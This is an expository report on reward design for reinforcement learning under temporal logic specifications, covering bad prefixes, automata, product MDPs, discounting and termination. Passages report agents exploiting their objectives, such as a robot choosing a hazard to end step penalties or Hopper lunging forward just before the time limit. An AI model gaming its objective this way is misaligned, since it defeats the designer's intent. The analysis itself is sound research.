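# Penalties and reward shaping for avoiding forbidden states in reinforcement learning with temporal logic specifications

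## What makes a failure irreversible under a temporal specification?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Many tasks are awkward to express as rewards, so some researchers state them in a temporal logic, a formal language for sentences such as "visit the charging station again and again" or "do not cross the bridge before the gate opens". The most common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1970s and computer scientists use mainly to verify software and hardware. A program can turn an LTL formula, the specification, into rewards that an ordinary learning algorithm can use to train the agent.

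Some violations of a temporal specification are permanent. If a robot must never drive onto a bridge while the gate is shut, doing so once violates the specification, and no later action can repair the violation. Designers may penalize the violation, give no reward after it, warn the agent beforehand or block the action, but each approach requires an exact description of what was violated and at which step. The concepts for this come mostly from logic and automata theory, and many predate their use in reinforcement learning.

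The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. This probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The rule may be random and may depend on the whole history. Following a policy produces a run, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. If the agent receives reward rₜ at step t, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Delaying a reward by 20 steps multiplies its contribution to the return by about 0.82 when γ = 0.99 and by about 0.12 when γ = 0.9. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with the highest expected return.

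In a small example environment, a robot starts in a cell with two routes to a goal cell. The short route takes one step and ends in the goal cell with probability 0.9 and in a hazard cell with probability 0.1. The long route passes through 19 intermediate cells and is certain to reach the goal on the twentieth step. The robot may also stay where it is for any number of steps. Its instruction is "no hazard until goal".

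The designer makes the instruction precise with a labelling function L, which gives each state the set of basic propositions that are true there. The goal cell is labelled g, the hazard cell is labelled h, and all other cells have no label. A run produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is true or false of that sequence. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), the logic has temporal operators. X φ ("next") means that φ holds one step later, F φ ("eventually") that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ ("always") that φ holds now and at every later step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. The robot's specification is ¬h U g. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it makes the formula true.

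"Until" requires g to occur eventually, which is easy to overlook in English. A weaker operator, W ("weak until"), drops this requirement, so ¬h W g also holds for a run that reaches neither the hazard nor the goal.

### Bad prefixes

A temporal logic formula describes infinite runs, but an observer sees only a finite part of a run. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call a finite sequence of labels a bad prefix if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is therefore also bad, which is what "irreversible" means here. A safety property is one for which every violating run has a bad prefix. For example, G ¬h is a safety property because any finite sequence that contains h is a bad prefix.

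A failure can be irreversible even when no single label is forbidden. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of the property "all zeros or all ones" over sequences of 0s and 1s. Both digits are allowed, but once a sequence contains 01 or 10, no continuation can satisfy the property.

The definition of safety comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which requires a violation to be irremediable and to happen at an identifiable point. The paper contrasts safety with liveness properties, which any finite execution can still be extended to satisfy. The formula GF a, "always eventually a", is a liveness property. A robot that has avoided a for a million steps can still visit a infinitely often afterward, so no finite prefix violates the formula. No finite prefix guarantees it either. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) calls a prefix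 "ugly" when no finite continuation can determine whether the formula holds, and under GF a every prefix is ugly.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification can therefore be irreversibly violated only through its safety part. They give "until" as an example of a property that is neither purely safety nor purely liveness. For the robot, the safety part is ¬h W g (no hazard comes before the goal) and the liveness part is F g (the goal is eventually reached). Stepping on the hazard before reaching the goal violates the safety part at that step, but if the robot stands still forever, there is no single step at which it violates the liveness part.

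### From formula to automaton

An agent needs a running record of where it stands with the specification, and an automaton with finitely many states can supply one. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, construct the record by rewriting. Their "after" function af(φ, v) takes a formula and the label set v of one step, and returns what the rest of the run has to satisfy. A plain proposition turns into "true" or "false" on the spot. "Next" loses its X. For "until" the rule is

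af(φ U ψ, v) = af(ψ, v) ∨ (af(φ, v) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Either ψ comes true now, or φ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. Applied to ¬h U g, the rule gives just three results:

- On an empty label set it returns ¬h U g unchanged.
- On a set that contains g it returns "true". This holds even if h is in the set as well, since "until" restricts only the steps before the goal.
- On a set that contains h but not g it returns "false".

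The formulas "true" and "false" rewrite to themselves whatever comes next, so the automaton has three states, one per remaining formula. It starts in *pending* and stays there while the robot meets neither label. It moves to *satisfied* on g and to *failed* on h without g, and it never leaves either of those states. The literature calls the failed state a trap, sink, trash or rejecting state; this report uses "failure state" for all of them. Bauer and colleagues derived the same three-state machine from a programming rule, ¬spawn U init, which forbids any thread from starting before a C++ program has finished initialising. Their machine outputs "inconclusive", "false" or "true".

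Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) recall in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every safety formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly its bad prefixes. Kupferman and Vardi showed that this automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and they proposed a smaller kind that catches at least one bad prefix of every violating run, though perhaps not the earliest. In their example G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), a step without p already guarantees a violation, because q cannot be both true and false at the next step, but a construction that follows the formula literally detects the contradiction one step late. The delay hardly matters for verification, but for a learning agent it moves the failure signal away from the action that caused the failure.

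Some formulas can't be reduced to reaching "true" or avoiding "false". The after function gives ¬h U g and ¬h W g the same three states and the same arrows, but they differ in their acceptance condition, the rule for which infinite runs of the automaton count as successes. For the strong "until", a run succeeds if it visits *satisfied* infinitely often, which is a Büchi condition. For the weak one, a run succeeds if it stays out of *failed*, so it can loop in *pending* forever and still succeed. For GF a, the Büchi condition can't be reduced to reaching a state once. Its automaton in the construction of Esparza and colleagues has two states, "still waiting for a" and "a has just come", and can always return from the second to the first. A run succeeds if it passes through the second infinitely often. There is no failure state because GF a has no bad prefixes.

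Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. For example, a Büchi automaton for FG a ("from some point on, always a") needs nondeterminism to choose that point. General nondeterministic automata allow too much choice, because the best choice may depend on events that have not happened yet, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts this choice. Its states are divided into an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic part that contains all of them. A run can jump from the initial part to the deterministic part but can never return. For FG a, the initial part is a single state that loops on every label. The jump leads to an accepting state that loops as long as a holds, and the first step without a leads to a sink.

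The translation of Esparza and colleagues produces automata of this kind with at most doubly exponential size, which is optimal in the worst case. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) extends optimal translation to formulas that can also refer to the past. Earlier methods for such formulas had to go through an intermediate nondeterministic automaton.

### Running the automaton alongside the environment

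Entering the hazard cell permanently violates ¬h U g only if the robot has not yet reached the goal. Once it has, the run satisfies the formula whatever happens next. Suppose the robot can walk from the hazard cell to the goal cell and back. If the reward depends only on the current cell, a robot that reached the goal first gets the same reward in that cell as one that went through the hazard first, although the former has succeeded and the latter has failed.

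The remedy is the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the environment moves from s to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from q to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), where δ is its transition function. Transitions to any other pair have probability zero. If the automaton has jumps, each becomes an extra action that changes q but not s, so the policy chooses when to jump.

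The example has 22 cells and three automaton states, which make 66 pairs, but the robot can reach only 24 of them. The start cell and the 19 intermediate cells occur with *pending*. The goal and hazard cells each occur twice, once with *satisfied* and once with *failed*. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute product states only as their algorithm meets them, so nobody has to write out the full list. They also point out that a policy may need to remember the past to satisfy a temporal formula, but that a policy without memory suffices once the agent can see the automaton state.

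The moment of failure depends on how the product is defined. In Hahn and colleagues' definition, the automaton reads the label of the state the agent leaves, so it is still in *pending* for one step while the robot stands on the hazard. A penalty tied to the automaton state therefore arrives one step later than under Hasanbeig and colleagues' definition and is discounted by one more factor of γ.

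Hasanbeig and colleagues observe that many exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. The robot's environment would satisfy this assumption if doors led from the goal and the hazard back to the start. The product would still not be ergodic, because no path leads from a pair containing *failed* back to one containing *pending*. An agent that continues after reaching the hazard gathers experience of the environment, but none of it comes from a run that can still succeed.

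Hasanbeig and colleagues locate failure in a general automaton by defining a non-accepting sink component as a largest possible set of states that can all reach one another and that contains no state from at least one of the accepting sets. They write that once a run enters such a component, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero under any policy. Hau and Abate use the same definition to stop simulations early and give them a value of 0. Taken literally, the definition is too broad. The *pending* state can reach itself, is not accepting and belongs to no larger set of this kind, so it would count as a sink, and the robot would have failed before it moved. The definition also needs to require that no arrow leads out of the component. Both papers clearly imply this, since they describe the sinks as inescapable.

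In automata with jumps, reaching a sink may mean that the policy jumped too early, not that the run violated the specification. Suppose a policy for FG a jumps too early, the robot then misses a once, and the automaton enters its sink. If a holds at every later step, the run still satisfies FG a, which has no bad prefixes, although the automaton has rejected it. In a deterministic automaton, such as the three-state one for ¬h U g, *failed* means exactly that the labels so far form a bad prefix.

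### Doomed before the failure

The formula alone determines which states are failures, but whether the agent can still avoid them depends on physics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not hit the pedestrian ahead but is too close and too fast to stop, even if it brakes at once. It calls a state irrecoverable if the state is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back, and a robot that has stumbled but has not yet hit the ground. It calls such states "safe but unviable" and argues, with some justification, that authors use "safe state" inconsistently, some to mean that no violation has occurred yet and others to mean that a violation can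 still be avoided.

If one cell beside the hazard in the running example is sheet ice, a robot on it slides into the hazard whatever it does, so the pair (ice, *pending*) is irrecoverable. Scattering sand on the ice would make the same pair recoverable without changing the formula, the labels or the automaton. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) formalizes this dependence on the dynamics for deterministic environments. The practitioner specifies the unsafe states in advance, and those states and the dynamics then uniquely determine the irrecoverable ones. The paper also defines a state as k-irrecoverable if a violation is certain within k steps under any control.

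A translation program can therefore derive the failure states from a designer's formula, but not the irrecoverable states, because finding those requires knowledge of how the environment changes. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues do not assume that an engineer can list the irrecoverable states. They assume instead that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, H*, of entering one. For the car, the time it needs to stop completely bounds how far ahead the agent must look.

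The definition becomes unclear when transitions are random. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps it nearly word for word: for any sequence of actions, there is some step at which the state is unsafe. Suppose a robot is in a cell where it slips into the hazard with probability one half at every step, whatever it does. Failure is not strictly inevitable, because the robot could avoid slipping forever, but the probability of that is zero. It seems more useful to define m(s, q) as the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve. It equals 1 when q is *failed*. Otherwise it is the minimum, over the available actions, of the average of m over the next states. An irrecoverable state is then one where m = 1 although q is not yet *failed*, which includes the robot's cell in this example.

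The recursion has more than one solution because staying put in the start cell makes m(start) refer to itself. The true value is the smallest solution, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need only an upper bound. They accept any function that equals 1 on the failure states and does not increase after one application of the recursion, taking the worst case over the transition probabilities consistent with the data. They use this bound to build a shield, a component that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions.

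Values of m between 0 and 1 also distinguish states that a binary definition would group together. At the start cell m = 0, because the long route is certain to avoid the hazard. If the short route took two steps and the robot could not turn back after the first, the halfway cell would have m = 0.1. Failure is possible but not certain from that cell, and a definition with only the categories "recoverable" and "irrecoverable" would call it recoverable, just like the start.

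### Three outcomes

A run of the robot can end in *satisfied*, end in *failed*, or stay in *pending* forever. The three simplest policies divide their runs among these outcomes as follows.

| Policy | Satisfied | Failed | Pending forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting forever violates ¬h U g because the robot never reaches the goal. Yet after any number of steps the robot could still take the long route and succeed, so no finite prefix of the run is bad and the automaton never enters *failed*. Waiting therefore has the same probability of entering *failed* as the long route, and a lower one than the short route, even though its probability of satisfying the specification is zero. A signal that depends only on the failure state can't distinguish waiting from taking the long route.

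The same outcome can occur without a choice. If the robot walks into a room that locks behind it and contains neither the goal nor the hazard, its satisfaction probability drops to zero, but it will never reach a failure state. Because m = 0 in that room, the room is not irrecoverable in the sense above, and an agent that learns only to keep m low has no reason to avoid it.

Whether a run that stays pending forever counts as a success depends on the formula. It does under the weak version ¬h W g and under plain G ¬h. For the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, given by Bauer and colleagues, the monitor's verdicts do not determine whether a run succeeds, even in the limit. A run where p alone holds at every step satisfies the formula and a run where q alone holds at every step violates it, but the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step of both.

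## Is it enough to pay nothing after a failure?

The simplest reward for the robot is 1 at the step when the automaton moves from *pending* to *satisfied* and 0 at every other step. Failure brings no penalty, but the automaton can never leave *failed*, so the robot loses its only chance to receive the 1. Waiting forever also gives a total of 0, so the agent prefers the long route to waiting.

A run that reaches the goal at step t without meeting the hazard first has a return of γᵗ, and every other run has a return of 0. If γ were 1, the expected return would equal the satisfaction probability, which is 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the long one. The agent would then take the long route even without a penalty for failure.

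With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the long route 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so the agent takes the short route and violates the specification in one run out of ten. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.899 and 0.980, and the agent takes the long route. The two routes have equal value when γ¹⁹ = 0.9, at γ ≈ 0.9945. The failure state gives a reward of 0 in both cases, so the risky choice comes from discounting rather than a missing penalty.

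Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard interpretation of the discount factor that makes the gamble easier to understand. Later rewards keep their full value, but the run may stop at random after any step, with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a robot on the long route then has an 18% chance that the run stops before it arrives, which is higher than the 10% risk of the hazard. The agent therefore risks a real, permanent failure to avoid a random stop that is only a way of interpreting the discount.

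A safe route that takes k extra steps has a lower expected return than a route with failure probability p whenever γᵏ < 1 − p. At γ = 0.999, the robot would still take the risky route if the safe one were 106 steps longer. It would also do so on the original map if the hazard struck once in a hundred attempts, because 0.999¹⁹ is about 0.981, which is below 0.99. No fixed γ below 1 is safe for every environment, and a designer who doesn't know the risks and distances in advance can't tell whether a given value is close enough to 1. But with γ = 1, a robot that waits a million steps before setting off scores as well as one that leaves at once. The reachability reduction of Hahn and colleagues and a scheme called eventual discounting are both meant to tie the return more closely to the satisfaction probability.

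### True endings and time limits

Training programs usually end the episode at failure and put the robot back at the start, rather than simulating the failure state forever. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual definition of the return treats the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0. Ending the episode at failure is therefore equivalent to giving zero reward forever after it.

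*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer can run. In AIXI's models of the environment, the probabilities of all possible next observations may sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, and show that every policy has the same value as it would in an environment with an added death state where the reward is always 0. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although no one specified that reward in the model. The zero is a convention, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers other ways to assign utility when a model predicts only a finite history.

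Ending the episode can also shorten training. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares ending the episode with continuing it in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning. In a deterministic environment with |S| states, of which |S_c| are invalid and inescapable, the paper shows that any algorithm that continues has a worst-case regret at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1) times that of a suitable algorithm that stops. If 50 of 100 states are invalid, the factor is almost 2.

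An episode can also end because a time limit runs out, and the learning algorithm must treat this case differently. Many algorithms keep an estimate v̂(s) of the expected return from each state s. After a move to s′ with reward r, they push the estimate for the previous state toward a target:

- r, if the run has truly ended;
- r + γ v̂(s′), if it has not.

This convention doesn't discount the reward of the move, so the values of both routes are divided by γ and their order stays the same. Using v̂(s′) in place of the rewards from the rest of the run is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues argue that when a time limit interrupts a task that would otherwise continue, the program should reset the robot but still use the second target.

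Suppose γ = 0.999 and the robot is in the ninth intermediate cell of the long route, with 11 steps to go. The cell's value is 0.999¹¹ = 0.989. The robot sometimes wastes steps during training, so a quarter of its moves out of this cell run into the time limit. If the program records these interruptions as true endings, a quarter of the targets are 0 and the estimate settles near 0.742. Even if no other cell is affected, this lowers the long route's estimated value from the start to 0.735. The short route's value is 0.899, so the robot takes the risky short route, although it should prefer the long one at this discount factor.

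The program treats a specification that is still pending as if it had failed. A robot that runs out of time on the long route has violated nothing, but it gets the same target as one that entered the hazard. No finite run can settle a formula such as GF a, so every episode ends at a time limit and this error affects them all.

Experiments show that the mistake matters. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with rewards of 50 for reaching one goal and 20 for another, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. An agent that treated time limits as endings always headed for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to go to the more valuable one, which is correct if the task has no deadline. They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, and with bootstrapping it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk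 in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that bootstrapping at time limits raised the total reward of simulated walking robots by roughly 10% to 20%. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) include the handling of episode endings among the design choices that give reinforcement learning its reputation for brittle results.

If the deadline belongs to the task, the first target is right and the agent needs to observe how much time remains. Its behaviour near the deadline may still surprise a designer who cares about permanent failures. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 per step and can't get out. An agent that observes the remaining time learns to stay until the last moment and then jump. Their Hopper agent also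 learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance and avoided the consequences of the fall.

### Costs and bonuses on the other steps

So far, every step before success or failure has given a reward of 0. Designers often add a small penalty per step to make an agent finish sooner, or a small positive reward to keep it going, and either one changes the effect of giving zero reward after failure. Suppose the robot can also step directly from the start into the hazard. With γ = 0.99 and the usual reward of 1 for success, its options have the following expected returns.

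| Additional reward | Short route | Long route | Wait forever | Straight into hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 per step in *pending* | 0.791 | −1.003 | −10 | −0.1 |
| +0.02 per step in *pending* | 0.911 | 1.182 | 2 | 0.02 |
| +0.01 per step, except in *failed* | 1.792 | 1.818 | 1 | 0.01 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the robot still prefers the short route. If someone closes that route, its best option is to walk into the hazard, because failure ends the penalties after one step, while the long route takes twenty. A higher discount factor doesn't help, since even at γ = 1 the long route is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the hazard is worth −0.1.

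Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example in *ROSARL*. Their agent must reach a goal two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away in the other direction. Each move gives a reward of −1, and both end states give 0 forever after. When moves are deterministic, the best policy goes directly to the unsafe state, for a total reward of −1 instead of −2. The choice reverses only if the penalty for the unsafe state outweighs the negative reward from the remaining journey to the goal.

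Martin and colleagues prove that an AIXI-like agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if all rewards are non-negative and some alternative has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses its behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it does here because the constant is added only while the agent is alive, and the value of death stays at 0.

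The same bias has distorted research on imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In one family of methods, a classifier estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and D is converted into a reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that one common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an agent may circle near the expert's path and collect reward instead of finishing the task. Another, log D, is never positive, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. The sign of the reward can therefore determine how long the agent survives, regardless of what it has learned about the expert. They address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too, instead of leaving it at 0.

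An algorithm with this bias can still score well if the task happens to reward it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two three-state environments that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states or go to a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prefers to stop early does well when rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

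### The alive bonus as a hidden penalty

A bonus for every step without failure is equivalent to a penalty for failure, even if the designer did not intend one. In the last row of the table, the robot receives 0.01 at every step unless it has failed, which is enough to make the long route best. Subtracting 0.01 from every reward, including those in *failed*, lowers every policy's return by 0.01 / (1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99, and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. This removes the bonus and puts a penalty of 0.01 on every step in *failed*, which equals a single penalty of 1 on entry.

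The bonus must continue after success for this to work. In the third row, the robot receives 0.02 per step only while the automaton is in *pending*. Waiting forever becomes the best policy because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends a stream of bonuses worth 2. Waiting forever would not be a problem under the weak version, ¬h W g, because it satisfies that formula.

Standard benchmarks contain such a bonus. Hopper, Ant (a four-legged robot) and Humanoid are simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, plus an "alive bonus" on every step until they fall, which ends the episode. According to Sun and colleagues, the bonus totals 1,000 for Hopper and 5,000 for Humanoid over a full episode. These episodes last 1,000 steps, so the bonus is 1 and 5 per step, respectively. By the calculation above, at γ = 0.99 it acts like a penalty for falling of up to 100 for Hopper and 500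 for Humanoid.

Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from all three tasks so that the task reward would not "implicitly encode the safety objective". With the bonus, an algorithm with no safety mechanism could have learned to stay upright to collect it, which would have made a comparison with algorithms designed for safety largely uninformative. They also tested an ordinary algorithm with the bonus restored, as a separate baseline. Even without the bonus, a robot rewarded for moving forward has some incentive to stay upright, because it loses future reward when it falls.

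Sun and colleagues removed the alive bonus during training to compare training with and without early termination, because the bonus is the same for every policy when episodes never end early. Their agents learned to walk when falling ended the episode, but not when the episode continued after a fall. This shows that termination can help even without an alive bonus, but in these tasks the best policy would avoid falling anyway. When the constraint changes which policy is best, their theorem guarantees the right policy only if the reward on termination is low enough, and 0 may not be low enough.

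### Termination as the only safety signal

Some robotics researchers deliberately use lost reward as the penalty. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, with limits on torque, joint speed, contact forces and other quantities. If the robot breaks a limit, the program multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ instead of subtracting a penalty, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation. After three steps in a row with δ = 0.25, the robot gets 42% of all later reward. The simulator doesn't reset the robot after a violation, so the robot can learn to recover.

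Withholding reward after a failure deters the agent only if it would otherwise have earned some, and Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are non-negative. They write that this assumption loses no generality for rewards with a lower bound, presumably because a designer can add a constant. But Martin and colleagues' result shows that adding a constant can change which policy is best when runs can end. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the method to a robot that navigates by camera, adds a "survival bonus" of 0.5 per step and sets negative total rewards to zero. The bonus makes the method usable, but it also determines how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a violation.

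Milosevic and colleagues calculate the effect exactly. In their model, the reward stream continues after each step with a probability that violations lower, and they combine this with the random stopping time that represents discounting. Adding a constant κ to every reward then adds κ times the probability that the stream survives until the stopping time. The alive bonus is therefore a weight on survival, like the one a constrained method would have to tune. In their simulations of human walking, the reward is 1 minus the effort. The constant 1 gave enough incentive to survive that they could train a model with 90 muscles without tuning a separate weight.

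For a temporal specification, δ = 1 is the natural choice because a failure is final. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that this can prevent learning. With more than 60 constraint terms, an untrained robot always violates at least one, so it receives no reward and can't tell better actions from worse ones. Agents trained this way earned a total reward of 0. The graded version earned 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for a more complicated constrained method. Chane-Sane and colleagues kept δ = 1 for a few hard limits, such as collisions of the robot's body, and raised the maximum δ for the others from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) also separates hard and soft limits for the same reason.

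The grading that makes learning possible also lets a policy gain reward overall by violating limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that under this objective the best policy will in general keep violating soft limits at some rate, whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. An average violation rate of 0.5% may be excellent for a torque limit that protects motors from wear, but it could be far too high under the formula G ¬h, where h means "torque too high", because a single violating step makes the run fail. Solo-12 makes 50 decisions per second, so a ten-second run contains 2.5 violating steps on average, and if they are spread evenly, every run fails.

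## How do translations from temporal logic to reward treat the failure state?

A translation from temporal logic to reward assigns rewards to the automaton's transitions so that the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Researchers have proposed several translations since 2014, and most give the failure state a reward of zero. They differ mainly in the reward they give for success and how they discount it, which determine whether zero is low enough to keep the agent away from failure.

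### Good and bad transitions

According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) were the first to attempt this with model-free learning, in which the agent never estimates the transition probabilities. They used a Rabin automaton, a deterministic automaton whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of transitions. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it takes the "bad" transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often and the "good" ones in Gᵢ infinitely often. The designer picks one pair i and rewards each transition e of the product by

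ρᵢ(e) = −R₋ if e is in Bᵢ, +R₊ if e is in Gᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where R₋ and R₊ are positive. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every return-maximizing policy does so too, provided that the ratio R₋/R₊ is high enough and the discount factor close enough to 1.

Under this rule, two automata that accept exactly the same runs can train opposite behaviour, because one may penalize the failure state while the other does not. The robot's formula ¬h U g needs only one pair, with the loop at *satisfied* in G. The loop at *failed* can be in B or not, because a run stuck there never takes a good transition again and fails either way. At γ = 0.99, if the loop is in B, the robot takes the long route once R₋/R₊ exceeds about 0.74. If B is empty, the robot never incurs the penalty R₋ and takes the short route whatever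 the ratio.

Hahn and colleagues refute the claim itself with two small grids. The first has four cells in a square, and the agent starts in one corner. It can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The start's row neighbour is labelled g₀, its column neighbour is labelled g₁, and the opposite corner has the forbidden label b. The formula is [(FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)] ∧ G ¬b, which requires the agent to eventually stay in one of the two neighbours forever and never enter the forbidden corner. An agent that goes once and then rests wherever it lands succeeds with probability 1.

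The Rabin condition has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, and the reward reflects only the pair the designer picked. Suppose it is the pair for g₀, and let x be the highest probability of settling in the g₀ cell from the start. The first move reaches that cell with probability p. Otherwise the agent lands in the g₁ cell, where resting would satisfy the formula but counts as failure for the chosen pair. The agent therefore moves on, returning to the start with probability 1 − p and entering the forbidden corner with probability p. This gives x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both are 2/3, so the agent enters the forbidden corner in a third of its runs, although it could have avoided that corner in all of them. Raising R₋ doesn't help, since under the chosen pair, resting in the other goal's cell is no better than entering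 the forbidden corner.

The second grid has the formula G ¬b ∧ GF g, which means never visit b and visit g infinitely often. A Büchi automaton can express this, so there is no pair to choose, B is empty and no transition has a negative reward. One action from the start guarantees success. A riskier action leads to a favourable cell with probability p and to an unfavourable cell otherwise. If all accepting transitions have the same reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action whenever p > 1/2, because average reward depends on how often g is visited, while the formula only requires that the visits never stop.

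Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a similar example for the discounted return. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a sink. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). They write that the agent prefers B for every α between 1/2 and 1 at any discount factor, but their formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.67 at γ = 0.5 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99. In the earlier example, raising γ stopped the robot from taking the short route because that route's advantage was early arrival. Here a higher γ makes the gamble more attractive because B's advantage is more frequent reward for the rest of time.

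### One extra state to reach

The scheme that Hahn and colleagues propose instead pays for success only once. They start from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and add a new state t, which leads only to itself, to the product. Each accepting transition now goes to t with probability 1 − ζ and to its original destination with probability ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

ρ(s, a) = 1 if s = t, and 0 otherwise,

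and the agent maximizes its average reward per step, which equals its probability of reaching t. A run that accepts forever reaches t with probability 1, whether it accepts at every step or at every tenth. The failure state needs no rule of its own: no accepting transition is available from there, so the agent can't reach t.

For the robot, the loop at *satisfied* is accepting, so every run that gets to the goal first also reaches t. The long route has value 1, the short route 0.9, and both waiting forever and walking into the hazard have value 0. These values hold for every ζ, so the robot takes the long route without any penalty. However, they assume no discounting. If a designer trains the robot on the same product with an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, the short route again has the higher value.

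The value of ζ matters when a run can take accepting transitions and then fail. After k of them, the run has already gone to t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, so the agent gets credit for a success that would not have lasted. Hahn and colleagues bound this error. Take a policy that depends only on the current product state. Let a be its probability of producing an accepting run, p(ζ) its probability of reaching t, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a set of states that it never leaves. Since 1 − ζᵏ ≤ k(1 − ζ),

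a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

A finite product has finitely many such deterministic policies. Let δ be the gap between the highest value of a and the next highest, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ)f_max < δ, then a suboptimal policy's p(ζ) is less than its a plus δ. That sum is at most the best policy's a, which is at most the best policy's p(ζ). The policy that maximizes the chance of reaching t therefore also maximizes the satisfaction probability. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, any ζ works, because p(ζ) equals 1 only when no failure is possible.

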